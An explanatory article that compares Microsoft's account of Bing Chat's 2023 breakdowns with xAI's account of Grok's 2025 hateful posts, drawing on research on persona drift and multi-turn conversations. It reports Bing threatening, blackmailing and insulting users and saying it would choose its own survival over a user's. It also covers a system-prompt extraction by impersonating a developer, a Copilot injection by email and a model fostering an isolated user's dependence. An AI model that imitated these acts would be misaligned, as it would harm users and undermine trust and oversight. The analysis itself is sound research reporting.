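# How Microsoft and xAI explained the breakdowns of Bing Chat in 2023 and Grok in 2025

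## Which parts of a chatbot can cause a breakdown?

In February 2023 Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft had just added to its search engine, threatened users and told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him. Microsoft blamed very long conversations. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update that had added outdated instructions to the text Grok worked from.

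Both companies attributed their chatbot's breakdown to something that happened to a language model. How much that explains depends on what parts a chatbot has and which of them can fail.

### From raw text to a reply

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers that predicts how a text continues, a word or part of a word at a time. Developers build one in two stages. First they train the network only to predict text, using a huge collection of books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. Engineers call the result a base model. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic, compares a base model to an author who has to keep track of the characters in a story. The researchers gave a base model a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and the model continued it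 with David writing her a lukewarm reference. To write that, the model needs some working representation of what David wants. The training collection also contains bigots, villains and fictional computers that turn on people, and a base model learns to continue their lines too.

A base model can already pass for an assistant if it is given suitable text to continue. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, which made a helpful answer the most likely continuation. Companies want more reliable behavior, so they add a second stage, post-training. They feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, have people or automated systems rate the replies, and adjust the network so that good replies become more likely and harmful ones less so.

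Post-training gives the model a persona, a consistent character with a name, a tone and apparent attitudes. How firmly the model keeps to that persona is an open research question. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three openly available models as they answered 240 questions while playing 275 different characters. In all three, the recordings differed mainly along a scale from ghosts, bards and tricksters at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, and the model's ordinary assistant character lay close to the consultants' end. The base model of one of the three, Google's Gemma 2 27B, was also available, and the main differences between characters were nearly the same in it. This suggests that the range of characters existed before post-training, which moved the model to one part of the range and, in the paper's phrase,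 "only loosely tethers" it there. The evidence is limited, because the comparison covers only one model and the base version was processing replies that the post-trained version had written. But the researchers also pushed the internal activity of base models towards the assistant end, which mainly brought out helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches and held back spiritual ones. They use the term persona drift for a slide out of the usual character into bizarre or harmful behaviour.

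All of this happens before any customer types a word. The remaining parts come into play afresh with every message.

The company puts a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user usually does not see, ahead of the conversation. Microsoft called Bing Chat's system prompt the metaprompt. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* reports that the metaprompt's rules included keeping answers short and declining to make jokes that could hurt a group of people. The context is all the text the model works from when it produces a reply, and the rest of it varies from one message to the next. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes Bing Chat's context as the user's new message, the recent conversation, the metaprompt and the top search results. This kind of model has no separate memory of a chat and works from the transcript, including its own earlier replies, so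 an odd remark at one turn (a user's message plus the chatbot's answer) becomes part of the input at the next. In a long conversation, the company's instructions may be a small fraction of the context.

Ordinary software assembles these pieces. In Bing Chat, a component called the Orchestrator turned a question into a series of internal searches and passed the results to the model, according to Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*. When a user summons Grok on X by typing "@grok" in a post, the software supplies the surrounding thread and a system prompt specific to that service. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, call such code scaffolding. It can add text that outsiders do not know about. In July 2025 the software developer Simon Willison noted that one of the sentences xAI blamed did not appear in the history of the system prompts the company had published.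 Software also acts on the finished reply. Microsoft ran filters that could withhold a harmful answer, change the subject or send the user back to ordinary search.

A fault in any of these parts can cause a breakdown, and there are examples for most of them. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model, which made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI's best guess was that several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone had combined badly. Ezell and colleagues also cite a fault in fetched text. Security testers got sensitive data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions, which the software then placed in the model's context.

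Grok is an example of a chatbot that broke down because of its system prompt. In May 2025, two months before the Hitler posts, it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and other unrelated topics. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, suspected the prompt. He told 404 Media that changing the network's numbers would have taken much longer and would have altered only the relevant answers. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the prompt, but thought that a botched round of extra training could look similar if a newly learned pattern spread to all answers. xAI then announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). This confirmed Guzdial's suspicion, but the symptoms alone would not have ruled out Riedl's alternative.

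### The knock and the glass

When someone knocks a glass with an elbow and it breaks, the knock and the glass's fragility both caused the break. A steel cup would have survived the same knock, so an explanation that mentions only the elbow is true but incomplete.

Philosophers call fragility a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that a glass is disposed to shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) proposes, roughly, that an object is disposed to break when struck if it has some property of its own that, together with the blow, would cause it to break. A language model's disposition is its tendency to write certain things under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. The trigger is the condition that brings out the tendency, such as a long conversation or a new instruction.

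Dispositions come in degrees, just as one glass can be more fragile than another. A language model can reply differently to the same input, so its disposition to write hateful replies is a rate, such as the number of hateful replies per thousand given a particular prompt and set of posts.

What counts as the trigger also depends on whether one is asking about the whole product or the model alone. Ezell and colleagues group the system prompt with training, among the factors that *predispose* a system to fail, because it stays the same from one conversation to the next. The user's messages and the fetched text *precipitate* the failure. That makes sense for the whole product, since Grok already had its instructions when a provocative post on X set off the failure. But xAI's statement of July 2025, reproduced on the website *groks instructies*, called the cause "independent of the underlying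 language model". If the question is about the model alone, the added instructions are part of the trigger, and it makes sense to ask how fragile the model was. Ezell and colleagues warn that the line between the two kinds of factor can blur.

Philosophers have also described cases in which an object's fragility doesn't match what happens when it is struck. A fragile glass packed in protective material will survive a blow, although the glass itself hasn't changed. In another case, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man nearby hates the sound so much that he tears the dish apart whenever he hears it. The dish isn't fragile, but it ends up in pieces after every blow. A chatbot could break down in a similar way to the dish. If a programmer's mistake caused the software to post a fixed hateful sentence under every thread, the language model would have played no part,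 and the description "independent of the underlying language model" would be exactly right.

So there are four questions to put to Microsoft and to xAI.

1. What was the trigger? Both companies named one, and the record may or may not bear them out.
2. What does the explanation say the model was disposed to do? Sometimes a company answers this in passing. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, its post from the first week, mentions that the model at times tries to "respond or reflect in the tone" of the user's questions. That is a statement about a disposition.
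3. Where did that disposition come from? It could be a leftover from the base model's training text, something that post-training put there, or a mixture.
4. What did the fix change? Deleting an instruction takes away the knock, and a cap on the length of conversations makes one kind of knock impossible. Retraining is closer to what glass-blowers do when they anneal glass, Lewis's example of changing the disposition itself.

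### Two models, two prompts

The difference between explaining the knock and explaining the glass shows up in numbers. Suppose a company changes its chatbot's system prompt and hateful replies follow. An engineer takes model A, the one in service, and model B, from another developer, and runs each of them with the old prompt and with the new one. The same 1,000 user posts go into each of the four cells, and someone counts the hateful replies. **These figures are invented.**

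| Hateful replies per 1,000 (invented) | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 120 |
| Model B | 1 | 4 |

In the top row, the model and the posts stay the same, so the change in prompt must account for the rise in the count from 2 to 120. The right-hand column shows that the model also matters, because the count falls from 120 to 4 when the model changes and the prompt doesn't. With samples of this size, the gap between 120 and 4 cannot be luck, but 1, 2 and 4 are too close together to rank. The models look alike in the left-hand column, so a safety test that used only the old prompt would have passed both. It would have missed model A's disposition, which was already there but almost never showed.

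The new prompt adds 118 hateful replies to model A but only 3 to model B. Statisticians call the difference between those increases, 118 − 3 = 115, an interaction, meaning the part of the effect that appears only when this prompt is used with this model. The interaction also makes it impossible to divide the blame between the prompt and the model. Restoring the old prompt removes 118 of the 120 hateful replies, while switching to model B instead removes 116, so the prompt is responsible for 98 per cent of them and the model for 97 per cent. Both percentages are correct, and they add up to far more than 100 because most of the replies needed both causes.

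Without the bottom row, the table would show only the company's tests of its own model. The company could truthfully report that the prompt caused the outbreak, but the top row doesn't show whether model B would have produced 4 hateful replies or 119. If model B would have produced 4, the company's model is unusually fragile. If it would have produced 119, switching to model B would not have helped, but that would not show that the model is irrelevant, because two language models that learned from much the same internet text may well share a weakness. The model would be irrelevant only if the hateful text came from somewhere else, as with the programmer's fixed sentence.

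xAI's evidence is of the top-row kind. The company ran ablations, tests that remove one part at a time to see which part the effect depends on, and identified three instructions as responsible, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported. That amounts to more columns with finer differences between the prompts. xAI also pointed out that its other services based on Grok models had behaved normally, but the faulty update sat in the code leading to the X account, so those services were running without the added instructions. The statement describes no run of the same instructions on another company's model.

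Using model A's own base model for the second row would help show where a disposition came from, because the gap between the rows would reflect what post-training did. High counts in both rows would mean that the tendency was already there after pretraining and that post-training failed to remove it, while a high count only in the post-trained model would point to post-training as the source. The comparison is rough because a base model does not reliably behave as an assistant and may respond to a post by writing more posts.

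Bing Chat's breakdowns could be compared between short and long conversations. Microsoft's post said the trouble occurred in conversations of "15 or more questions" but gave no counts for either group.

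## What did Bing Chat do in February 2023, and what did Microsoft say had caused it?

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. Its chat mode used a mix of Microsoft and OpenAI technology, including GPT-4, according to a paper that Microsoft (2023) published in April. OpenAI had not announced GPT-4 in February, so the testers were among the first people outside the two companies to talk to it.

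Microsoft blamed long conversations, so it matters at which turn each one went wrong. Some testers published all or most of a conversation, so readers can count the turns. For others, the public record includes only the chat's duration or a screenshot from an unknown point in it.

### The leaked rules, the Avatar quarrel and the lost memory

The trouble began on 8 February, when a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got Bing Chat to reveal its metaprompt. A day later Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, did the same. He claimed to be a developer at OpenAI and asked the chatbot to print "the full Sydney document" without running a web search. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reproduced the several dozen rules that it printed. The rules gave the chatbot's codename as Sydney, which it was not to disclose. Its replies were to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". It could use the greeting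 "This is Bing" only at the start of a conversation, and it had to refuse anyone who asked for the rules, because these were "confidential and permanent".

On 14 February Microsoft confirmed to *The Verge* that the rules were genuine. Other people also got nearly the same rules out of the chatbot by different methods, which made it less likely that the chatbot had made them up, as language models often do.

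On 12 February a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked Bing Chat where *Avatar* was showing. After some confusion with the 2009 film, the chatbot replied that the sequel would come out on 16 December 2022 and was therefore not in cinemas yet. The user asked for the date, and Bing Chat correctly gave 12 February 2023. When the user objected that 2022 was not in the future, the chatbot then said that it was 12 February 2022 and that the user would still have to wait ten months.

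Bing Chat then suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, might have a virus. When the user wrote "you are wrong trust me on this one", the chatbot accused the user of wasting its time. It later wrote "You have not been a good user" and "I have been a good Bing", and repeated both sentences in each of its next two replies. The last reply Willison quotes offered the user a choice between apologising, changing the subject and starting again "with a better attitude".

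Willison published highlights of the conversation, which include 12 user messages. At least one exchange seems to be missing, because the user at one point responds to a claim that does not appear in them. The hostility may therefore have begun at the ninth or tenth turn, or somewhat later if Willison left out more.

Willison included full screenshots of a second, shorter Reddit conversation, in which Bing Chat began expressing distress at the third of five turns. The user, yaosio, asked whether it could remember their previous session. Bing Chat said it could and offered to recall the conversation, but produced an empty box. When yaosio pointed this out in the third message, it wrote several sentences about having forgotten things and not knowing what to do. Asked in the fourth message how this made it feel, it wrote that it felt "sad and scared". In the fifth, yaosio explained that Microsoft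 had designed it this way, and Bing Chat asked, "Why do I have to be Bing Search?"

Both conversations became public through screenshots from strangers, which could have been faked. Willison thought this unlikely because the exchanges matched what other users were getting from Bing, including the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had written at length about his own sessions.

### The threat to Marvin von Hagen

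Five days after von Hagen posted the leaked rules on Twitter, he told Bing Chat his name. He asked what it knew about him, what its honest opinion of him was, and whether protecting its rules from him mattered more than not harming him.

The software searched for his name and for "Bing Chat", and the results brought his posts about the leak into the context. In the version Willison quotes, the chatbot named his university, counted his Twitter followers and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety". It wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him, and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. Parts of the reply come almost word for word from the metaprompt, including the phrase "confidential and permanent" and the list of instructions for handling a harmful request.

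The reply opens with "Hello, this is Bing". The rules reserved that greeting for the start of a conversation, so this was apparently the first turn. The greeting is strong evidence but not proof, because Bing Chat did not always follow its rules.

Published versions of the chatbot's reply to von Hagen differ. In his post on the forum LessWrong, *Sydney (aka Bing) found out I tweeted her rules and is pissed*, it calls him a threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* has "a threat to my security and privacy". Most likely he asked more than once and got much the same answer each time. If so, the model wrote such replies fairly readily under these conditions. Tangermann's *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* reported another line from von Hagen's screenshots, in which the chatbot wrote that between his survival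 and its own it "would probably choose my own". The published quotation does not show at which turn that line came.

### Kevin Roose, the Associated Press and Seth Lazar

Roose's conversation with Bing Chat took place on the evening of the same day, Tuesday 14 February, and lasted two hours (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft...*). Bing Chat called itself Sydney, told Roose it was in love with him, and tried to convince him that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. Roose has said that he was trying to push the system out of its comfort zone. The *New York Times* published the transcript, but press reports give the conversation's length only in hours and don't say at which turn Bing Chat first declared its love. A two-hour typed conversation would normally include well over 15 questions.

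Late in the conversation, Roose tried to change the subject and asked for help buying a rake. Bing Chat gave him a detailed list of things to consider, then went back to telling him that it wanted to love him and be loved by him. *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), an NPR report carried by the Boston station GBH, describes the exchange.

On Wednesday 15 February, Bing Chat became hostile towards Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press (AP). It complained about past news coverage of its mistakes, then called him ugly, short and overweight and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. It also insisted that it had evidence tying him to a murder in 1990, according to Newser's *Microsoft: We're Working on Fixes for 'Belligerent' Bing Bot*. The AP's story, printed in the Arizona Daily Star, calls this a "long-running conversation".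 The reports don't give the number of turns in the conversation or the turn at which the first insult came.

The AP asked Microsoft and the chatbot for comment on the Thursday. Microsoft declined. The chatbot replied that it had no memory of talking to the AP or of comparing anyone to Hitler, and that the scenario sounded "very extreme and unlikely". It was right that it had no memory of the conversation, since a new session began without the old transcript.

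Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted about his own exchange with Bing Chat on 16 February. It told him that it could blackmail him, hack him, expose him and ruin him. His post, which My Modern Met reproduces, describes a threat to kill him "for exposing its plans to @kevinroose". The threats appeared on his screen and then vanished, presumably because one of Microsoft's filters caught the reply after it had begun to appear. Nobody seems to have published how many turns came before the threats.

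### Microsoft's post of 15 February

Microsoft published its explanation on the Wednesday night, in an unsigned post from the Bing team. Most of the post is good news. Testers in over 169 countries had tried the product, and 71 per cent of them gave its answers a thumbs-up. The post covers the breakdowns under the heading "Chat", between a passage on how easy the feature was to find and a section on slow loading and broken links.

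Microsoft wrote that in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" Bing could become repetitive, or users could prompt or provoke it into replies that were "not necessarily helpful or in line with our designed tone". It gave two reasons. First, a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering. Second, the model sometimes tried to answer in the tone of the user's questions, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". Microsoft added that most people would not run into this because it was a "non-trivial scenario that requires a lot of prompting".

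Microsoft's post does not mention threats, declarations of love, insults or the name Sydney. Someone who had read nothing else about Bing that week would have thought the chatbot only rambled and was sometimes a little rude. The *Times* did not run Roose's column until the morning after the post, which partly explains these omissions. But von Hagen had published Bing's threat against him the day before the post, and the Avatar quarrel was already circulating. Microsoft also knew about Roose's conversation, because its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had discussed it with him that Wednesday. In the post, Microsoft thanks people for testing the limits of the service and mentions "a few 2 hour chat sessions", but does not describe them.

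Microsoft's main claim was that bad replies can occur in sessions of 15 or more questions. People have applied this more broadly than its wording supports. Microsoft did not write that bad replies occur only in such sessions, so a threat on the first turn does not strictly contradict the claim. Such a threat is harder to reconcile with the remark about "a lot of prompting" and the reassurance that most people would never see the problem.

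To address the confusion, Microsoft was considering a tool that would let users clear the context or start again. For mirroring, it was looking at ways to give users "more fine-tuned control". In the same post, it said it planned to send the model four times as much fetched data for questions about things like financial reports. So Microsoft was worried about long runs of questions, not about a large amount of text in the context in itself.

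### What Microsoft's staff added, and the caps

Scott told Roose that the further a user tries to tease the model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from "grounded reality". Hallucination is the usual term for a language model's tendency to make things up. In Scott's explanation, each strange reply takes the conversation further from the facts, and the next reply starts from there. Confusion about the question and the user's tone are not the main problem. His explanation fits how a chatbot works, since it bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. It also implies that the user steers the conversation, since the user does the teasing.

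Scott called the conversation with Roose "part of the learning process" and said that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, made a similar argument to NPR. He said that Microsoft had not expected testers to hold hours-long conversations that turned personal, and that a company can find only so much in a laboratory. He described the bad cases as "literally a handful of examples" among many thousands of testers, who by then numbered a million.

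The claim that the failures could not have been found in the laboratory depends on the claim that long conversations caused them. A company could easily fail to test for a two-hour conversation about love and marriage, because such a conversation can go in endless ways. But a tester could find a failure on the first or third turn by typing a few questions about the chatbot's rules or its memory. Fortune (2023) also reported, alongside Scott's remark, a complaint from a user in India whom an earlier version of the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed" months before. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that the chatbot had not been released responsibly, given how many people would interact with it.

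Mehdi's "handful" also needs care because he was comparing the cases that had made the news with the number of people who had access. The comparison leaves out the number of hostile replies that testers saw but never posted, which only Microsoft could have supplied.

On Friday 17 February, two days after the first post, Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. The only cause it gave was that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model"; it no longer mentioned mirroring. After the fifth turn, the software prompted the user to start a new topic, and clicking a broom icon cleared the context.

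Microsoft supported the cap by saying that the "vast majority" of testers found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures show that the cap would inconvenience few people, but not whether long conversations had caused the trouble, because neither figure counts bad replies. They also use different units. If a message is one contribution from either side, 50 messages make 25 turns, and the share of conversations that passed 15 questions remains unknown.

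The cap does not follow closely from the explanation either. If trouble started at about 15 questions, a limit of 10 or 12 would have been enough. Microsoft may have wanted a safety margin or seen trouble earlier, but it did not explain the choice. The daily limit is even harder to explain, because clearing the context between sessions removes whatever confusion had built up, so a tenth session in a day should be no riskier than the first. A daily limit mainly reduces how many sessions people can try.

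Four days later Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 chats a day. It said it intended to bring back longer chats and was working out how to do so responsibly, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. The following week's release notes listed a counter showing users how many turns they had left, and three tone settings. "Precise" gave shorter answers that kept closer to search results, "Creative" gave longer, more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" fell in between. These settings look like the "fine-tuned control" that Microsoft had promised as its answer to mirroring. They let users choose how expansive the chatbot should be, which is different from preventing it from threatening people.

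Two other changes affected the content of the replies. Bing Chat began to decline many questions with a stock sentence saying that it preferred not to continue the conversation, followed by a praying-hands emoji, and later in February it was ending chats in which users asked about its feelings. Microsoft also reported in the same release notes that it had improved behaviours that made replies "appear defensive or adversarial". This could refer to the hostility of the first week, but it could equally refer to the curt refusals Microsoft had just introduced, because the same sentence mentions replies that were "unnecessarily constrained".

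### Does a model that mirrors and loses its place fit the cases?

In Microsoft's account, the model picks up the user's tone and, after many questions, loses track of which one it is answering. A chatbot with only these two tendencies would be pleasant to pleasant users. It would get confused late in a long conversation, but it would become threatening only if its user did.

The table sets the cases against the length explanation.

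| Case | Date | When it went wrong | Would a five-turn cap have ended the chat first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar quarrel | 12 February | Eighth user message quoted, possibly a little later in the full chat | Yes |
| Lost memory | By 15 February | Third of five turns | No |
| Threat to von Hagen | 14 February | Apparently the first turn | No |
| Kevin Roose | 14 February | Unstated point in a two-hour chat | Probably |
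| Associated Press | 15 February | Unknown, in a "long-running" chat | Unknown |
| Seth Lazar | 16 February | Unknown | Unknown |

In all three conversations with a visible turn count, the trouble seems to have begun before the fifteenth question. These short cases show that a breakdown did not require a long conversation, but they don't show that most breakdowns came early. People can post a five-turn conversation as screenshots, while a two-hour one usually reaches the public as a summary, so the cases with a count are mostly short. A GeekWire reporter who used Bing every day also warned that the coverage, including his own, concentrated on edge cases.

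Length could still have made things much worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 100 conversations is very long, and that 2 per cent of these go wrong, against 0.1 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, the 1,000 very long ones would produce 20 breakdowns and the other 99,000 would produce 99. Great length would then make a breakdown twenty times as likely, yet about five out of six breakdowns would happen in shorter conversations. Microsoft may have seen in its records that long sessions went wrong far more often, and reported this honestly. That would justify a cap but would not explain the threat von Hagen received, and experiments on long conversations can show only whether length has such an effect in general.

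The explanation that Bing Chat was confused about which question it was answering fits these cases badly. In the Avatar quarrel, the chatbot had the year wrong, but every reply that Willison quotes answers the message just before it. Roose's question about a rake is a better test because it came late in a very long session and changed the subject, which ought to have tripped up a confused model. Bing Chat answered it in detail, then went back to a subject that Roose was trying to leave. That looks more like an inability to drop a subject than confusion about the question.

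Microsoft also said that Bing became repetitive in long sessions. In the Avatar quarrel, Bing repeated its sentences about the good user and the good Bing in three consecutive replies. The repetition had started by about the tenth turn.

Mirroring is a better explanation, but only if it covers more than tone. Curious_Evolver's messages were blunt but never abusive, and one asked why the chatbot sounded aggressive, so copying their tone would have produced only a mild disagreement. Bing Chat also turned the user's wording around and made it harsher. When the user wrote "you are wrong trust me on this one", it replied that the user was the one who was wrong and should trust it on this one. When the user claimed to have had "a good intention towards you at all times", it answered that the user had shown only bad intention, at all times.

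One possible reason is that a language model continues a text, and one side of a quarrel is naturally followed by the other. Bing Chat may have been writing the opponent that the exchange seemed to call for, much as the base model that Marks and colleagues tested wrote David's lukewarm reference for Linda. This is a conjecture, since outsiders could not examine the model. It would also explain the conversation about memory, in which Bing Chat expressed distress at the third turn, after the user had merely remarked that a box was empty. The user's tone showed no distress to mirror, but a character that has just found its memory gone might well write that way.

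Von Hagen's tone was friendly, but his question raised the idea of harm, and the search results described him extracting the chatbot's rules. If the model was reflecting something, it was reflecting the whole context, including the pages it fetched. That is a broader tendency than the one Microsoft described, and a user can trigger it unknowingly, because the software chooses the pages. "A lot of prompting" does not describe this case, in which one question and two searches were enough.

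Most of these conversations were also about Bing Chat itself, a subject that Microsoft's explanation leaves out. Von Hagen had published its rules, yaosio asked about its memory, the AP had reported its mistakes, and the threat to Lazar concerned its supposed plans. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) includes in its timeline a 14 February Ars Technica story headlined "AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article". Even the Avatar user had told the chatbot that it was new and therefore incorrect. The pattern may be partly a selection effect, because people who enjoy testing a chatbot tend to ask it about itself and to post those conversations. But when Microsoft made Bing Chat end conversations about its feelings, it was restricting a subject, and neither of its February posts had named the subject of a conversation as a cause.

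## Do long conversations change how a language model behaves?

Microsoft has not published its own counts, but researchers have held long conversations with other language models and measured what changed. They distinguish three effects: a model can lose track of what the user wants, copy the user's tone, or slide into a different character. In its post, Microsoft named confusion and mirroring as causes but did not mention a change of character.

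### How each reply feeds the next

A language model continues the text of the conversation, which includes the chatbot's earlier replies. Those replies are evidence about what kind of speaker the assistant is. In a story, a character who has just snapped at someone is usually still angry in the next line, and a model that predicts text well will reproduce that pattern.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds at the start of a chat are 99 to 1 that the assistant is a polite helper and not a resentful one, and that a resentful assistant is 20 times as likely to make a certain odd remark. After one such remark, the odds that it is a polite helper fall to about 5 to 1. After a second, the odds are about 4 to 1 that it is resentful. A language model's predictions should shift in the same direction, although the model does not do this calculation.

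Ordinary replies have the opposite effect, so a long chat about spreadsheets should make the chatbot more likely to remain a polite helper. On this account, length matters only because it gives the chatbot more chances to write something odd and more turns in which to build on it. If each turn had a 1 in 200 chance of producing an odd reply, the chance of at least one would be about 2.5 per cent in a 5-turn chat and about 14 per cent in a 30-turn chat.

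A long conversation could also weaken the effect of the company's instructions, known as the system prompt. If the system prompt has 1,000 words and each turn adds 250, it makes up 80 per cent of the context after the first turn and 21 per cent after the fifteenth. To produce the next word, a model gives each earlier piece of text a weight, known as attention, and the weights add up to one. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out that if the model spread these weights evenly, the system prompt's share of attention would shrink in step with its share of the text.

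Real models do not spread attention evenly. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), an early study of the problem, tracked how much attention LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, gave to its system prompt. That share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped from one turn to the next. The study also found that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, but it showed only that the drift and the drop in attention happened together. The 2026 paper reports an experiment that supports a causal link, though it warns that attention weights are a poor guide to what information a model actually uses. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Robinette and colleagues (2026), who found that several kinds of model followed instructions less well as conversations grew.

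### Losing track of the question

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of Microsoft's first cause, confusion about which question the model is answering. Researchers from Microsoft and Salesforce took 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving school maths problems, and split each into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

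The researchers ran more than 200,000 of these conversations with 15 models. On average, scores were 39 per cent lower than when the model received the whole task at once. Listing all the pieces in a single message preserved about 95 per cent of the original score, so the drop did not come from how the researchers had cut up the tasks.

The models tended to guess the missing details, give a full answer too early, and keep relying on that answer after the user had supplied new facts. Longer replies contained more guesses, which made it harder to separate what the user had asked for from what the model had assumed. Microsoft described a similar problem with Bing Chat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 when it received the whole task in one message and 59 when the task arrived in pieces. Restating every piece in a final message raised the score only to about 77, with the model's earlier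 attempts still in the transcript.

However, models can become unreliable well before a fifteenth question. In a smaller test, the researchers split the same tasks into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both became unreliable with two pieces, and splitting the tasks further made little difference.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation. They attribute the drop to models misunderstanding what the user means, rather than to a loss of ability, and report that a method for reducing these misunderstandings made the drop considerably smaller. Under either explanation, the failures are wrong answers to maths problems or faulty code. Such confusion could explain why a chatbot insists on the wrong year, but not why it becomes hostile about it.

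### Copying the user's tone

The mirroring that Microsoft described fits a principle from linguistics that people feel pressure to match the politeness or rudeness of the person they are talking to, often by reusing that person's words. Someone who hears "you stupid idiot" is likely to answer "no, you stupid idiot". Bing Chat similarly used the user's own phrases against him in the *Avatar* quarrel.

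Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper of Lancaster University tested whether ChatGPT follows the principle too. For *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (2026), they took five real, filmed arguments over parking spaces and gave ChatGPT 4.0 one side of each, turn by turn, along with the preceding turns. They then compared its replies with those of the people in the videos. ChatGPT's replies gradually became rude as the rudeness continued. It often avoided open insults and used sarcasm or insinuation, which can be just as offensive.

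The rudeness built up over the exchange, which supports the idea that length matters, but the setup also encouraged it. The researchers asked for the most plausible response to the latest message, Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*. ChatGPT was therefore writing lines for an angry driver, and the experiment does not show that it would insult a customer who was rude to it. Tantucci and Culpeper cite an earlier study by Quan and Chen (2025), who sent ChatGPT 4.0 artificially rude prompts and found that its replies became less engaged but not openly rude.

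These results fit Microsoft's second cause reasonably well, but only where the user is hostile.

### Moving to a different character

Lu and colleagues measured this change of character by placing every reply in a conversation on their scale from consultants to ghosts and tricksters. Three leading commercial models played the user. Each held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects with each of the tested models, which were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

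In conversations about coding and writing, all three models stayed close to their usual assistant character. In conversations that resembled therapy, and in philosophical ones about whether AI is self-aware, they moved steadily away from it. The models had no system prompt, so fading instructions cannot explain why they drifted from the character that post-training had given them.

Moving away from the assistant end of the scale made harmful behaviour possible but did not always lead to it. The researchers had Qwen play an assigned character for one turn and then asked it a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the first reply had fallen from the assistant end, the more often Qwen answered the harmful question, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The character also mattered. A model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing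 an angel, although both had moved about equally far.

Some of the longer conversations became alarming. In one, a simulated user kept telling Qwen that the model was more than a pattern-matcher. Qwen hedged at first, but by the end it was telling the user, whose family was worried, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." In another, it promised an isolated and distressed user "I will be with you forever" and did not encourage any contact with other people.

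The researchers then replayed these conversations with the same user messages, but stopped the model's internal activity from moving past a set point on the scale. With this limit, the model kept hedging in the conversation about its mind and steered the isolated user towards other people. Because the user messages were the same, the limit must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that the shift in character helped cause the harmful replies.

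Microsoft's two causes, confusion about the question and imitation of the user's tone, don't describe a model's shift into a different character. A model can follow the question while answering as someone else, and the new character need not share the user's tone. Microsoft's Kevin Scott came closest when he said that a user could tease the model further and further from reality, but he was talking about factual accuracy.

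### Does length or subject matter more?

Conversations on all four subjects in Lu's experiment had the same limit of 15 turns, yet coding hardly moved the models and therapy moved them a long way. That is strong evidence that the subject matters more than the number of turns, at least up to 15. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale. The messages that moved models furthest included emotional confessions, demands to describe inner experience, and complaints that the model was hiding behind its training. Requests for a checklist or an explanation kept the models in place.

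Bing Chat's users had been asking about its memory, rules and feelings, the kind of conversation that changed how these models behaved. In one of the Qwen conversations, the first message told the model to play a broker in illegal stock tips. After the user had asked enough practical questions, Qwen returned to its usual character, and it then refused a request about fake passports in half of the runs. Bing Chat, by contrast, answered Kevin Roose's practical question about a rake and went straight back to talking about love. One question may not have been enough to restore its usual character, or the Bing model may have been harder to bring back than Qwen.

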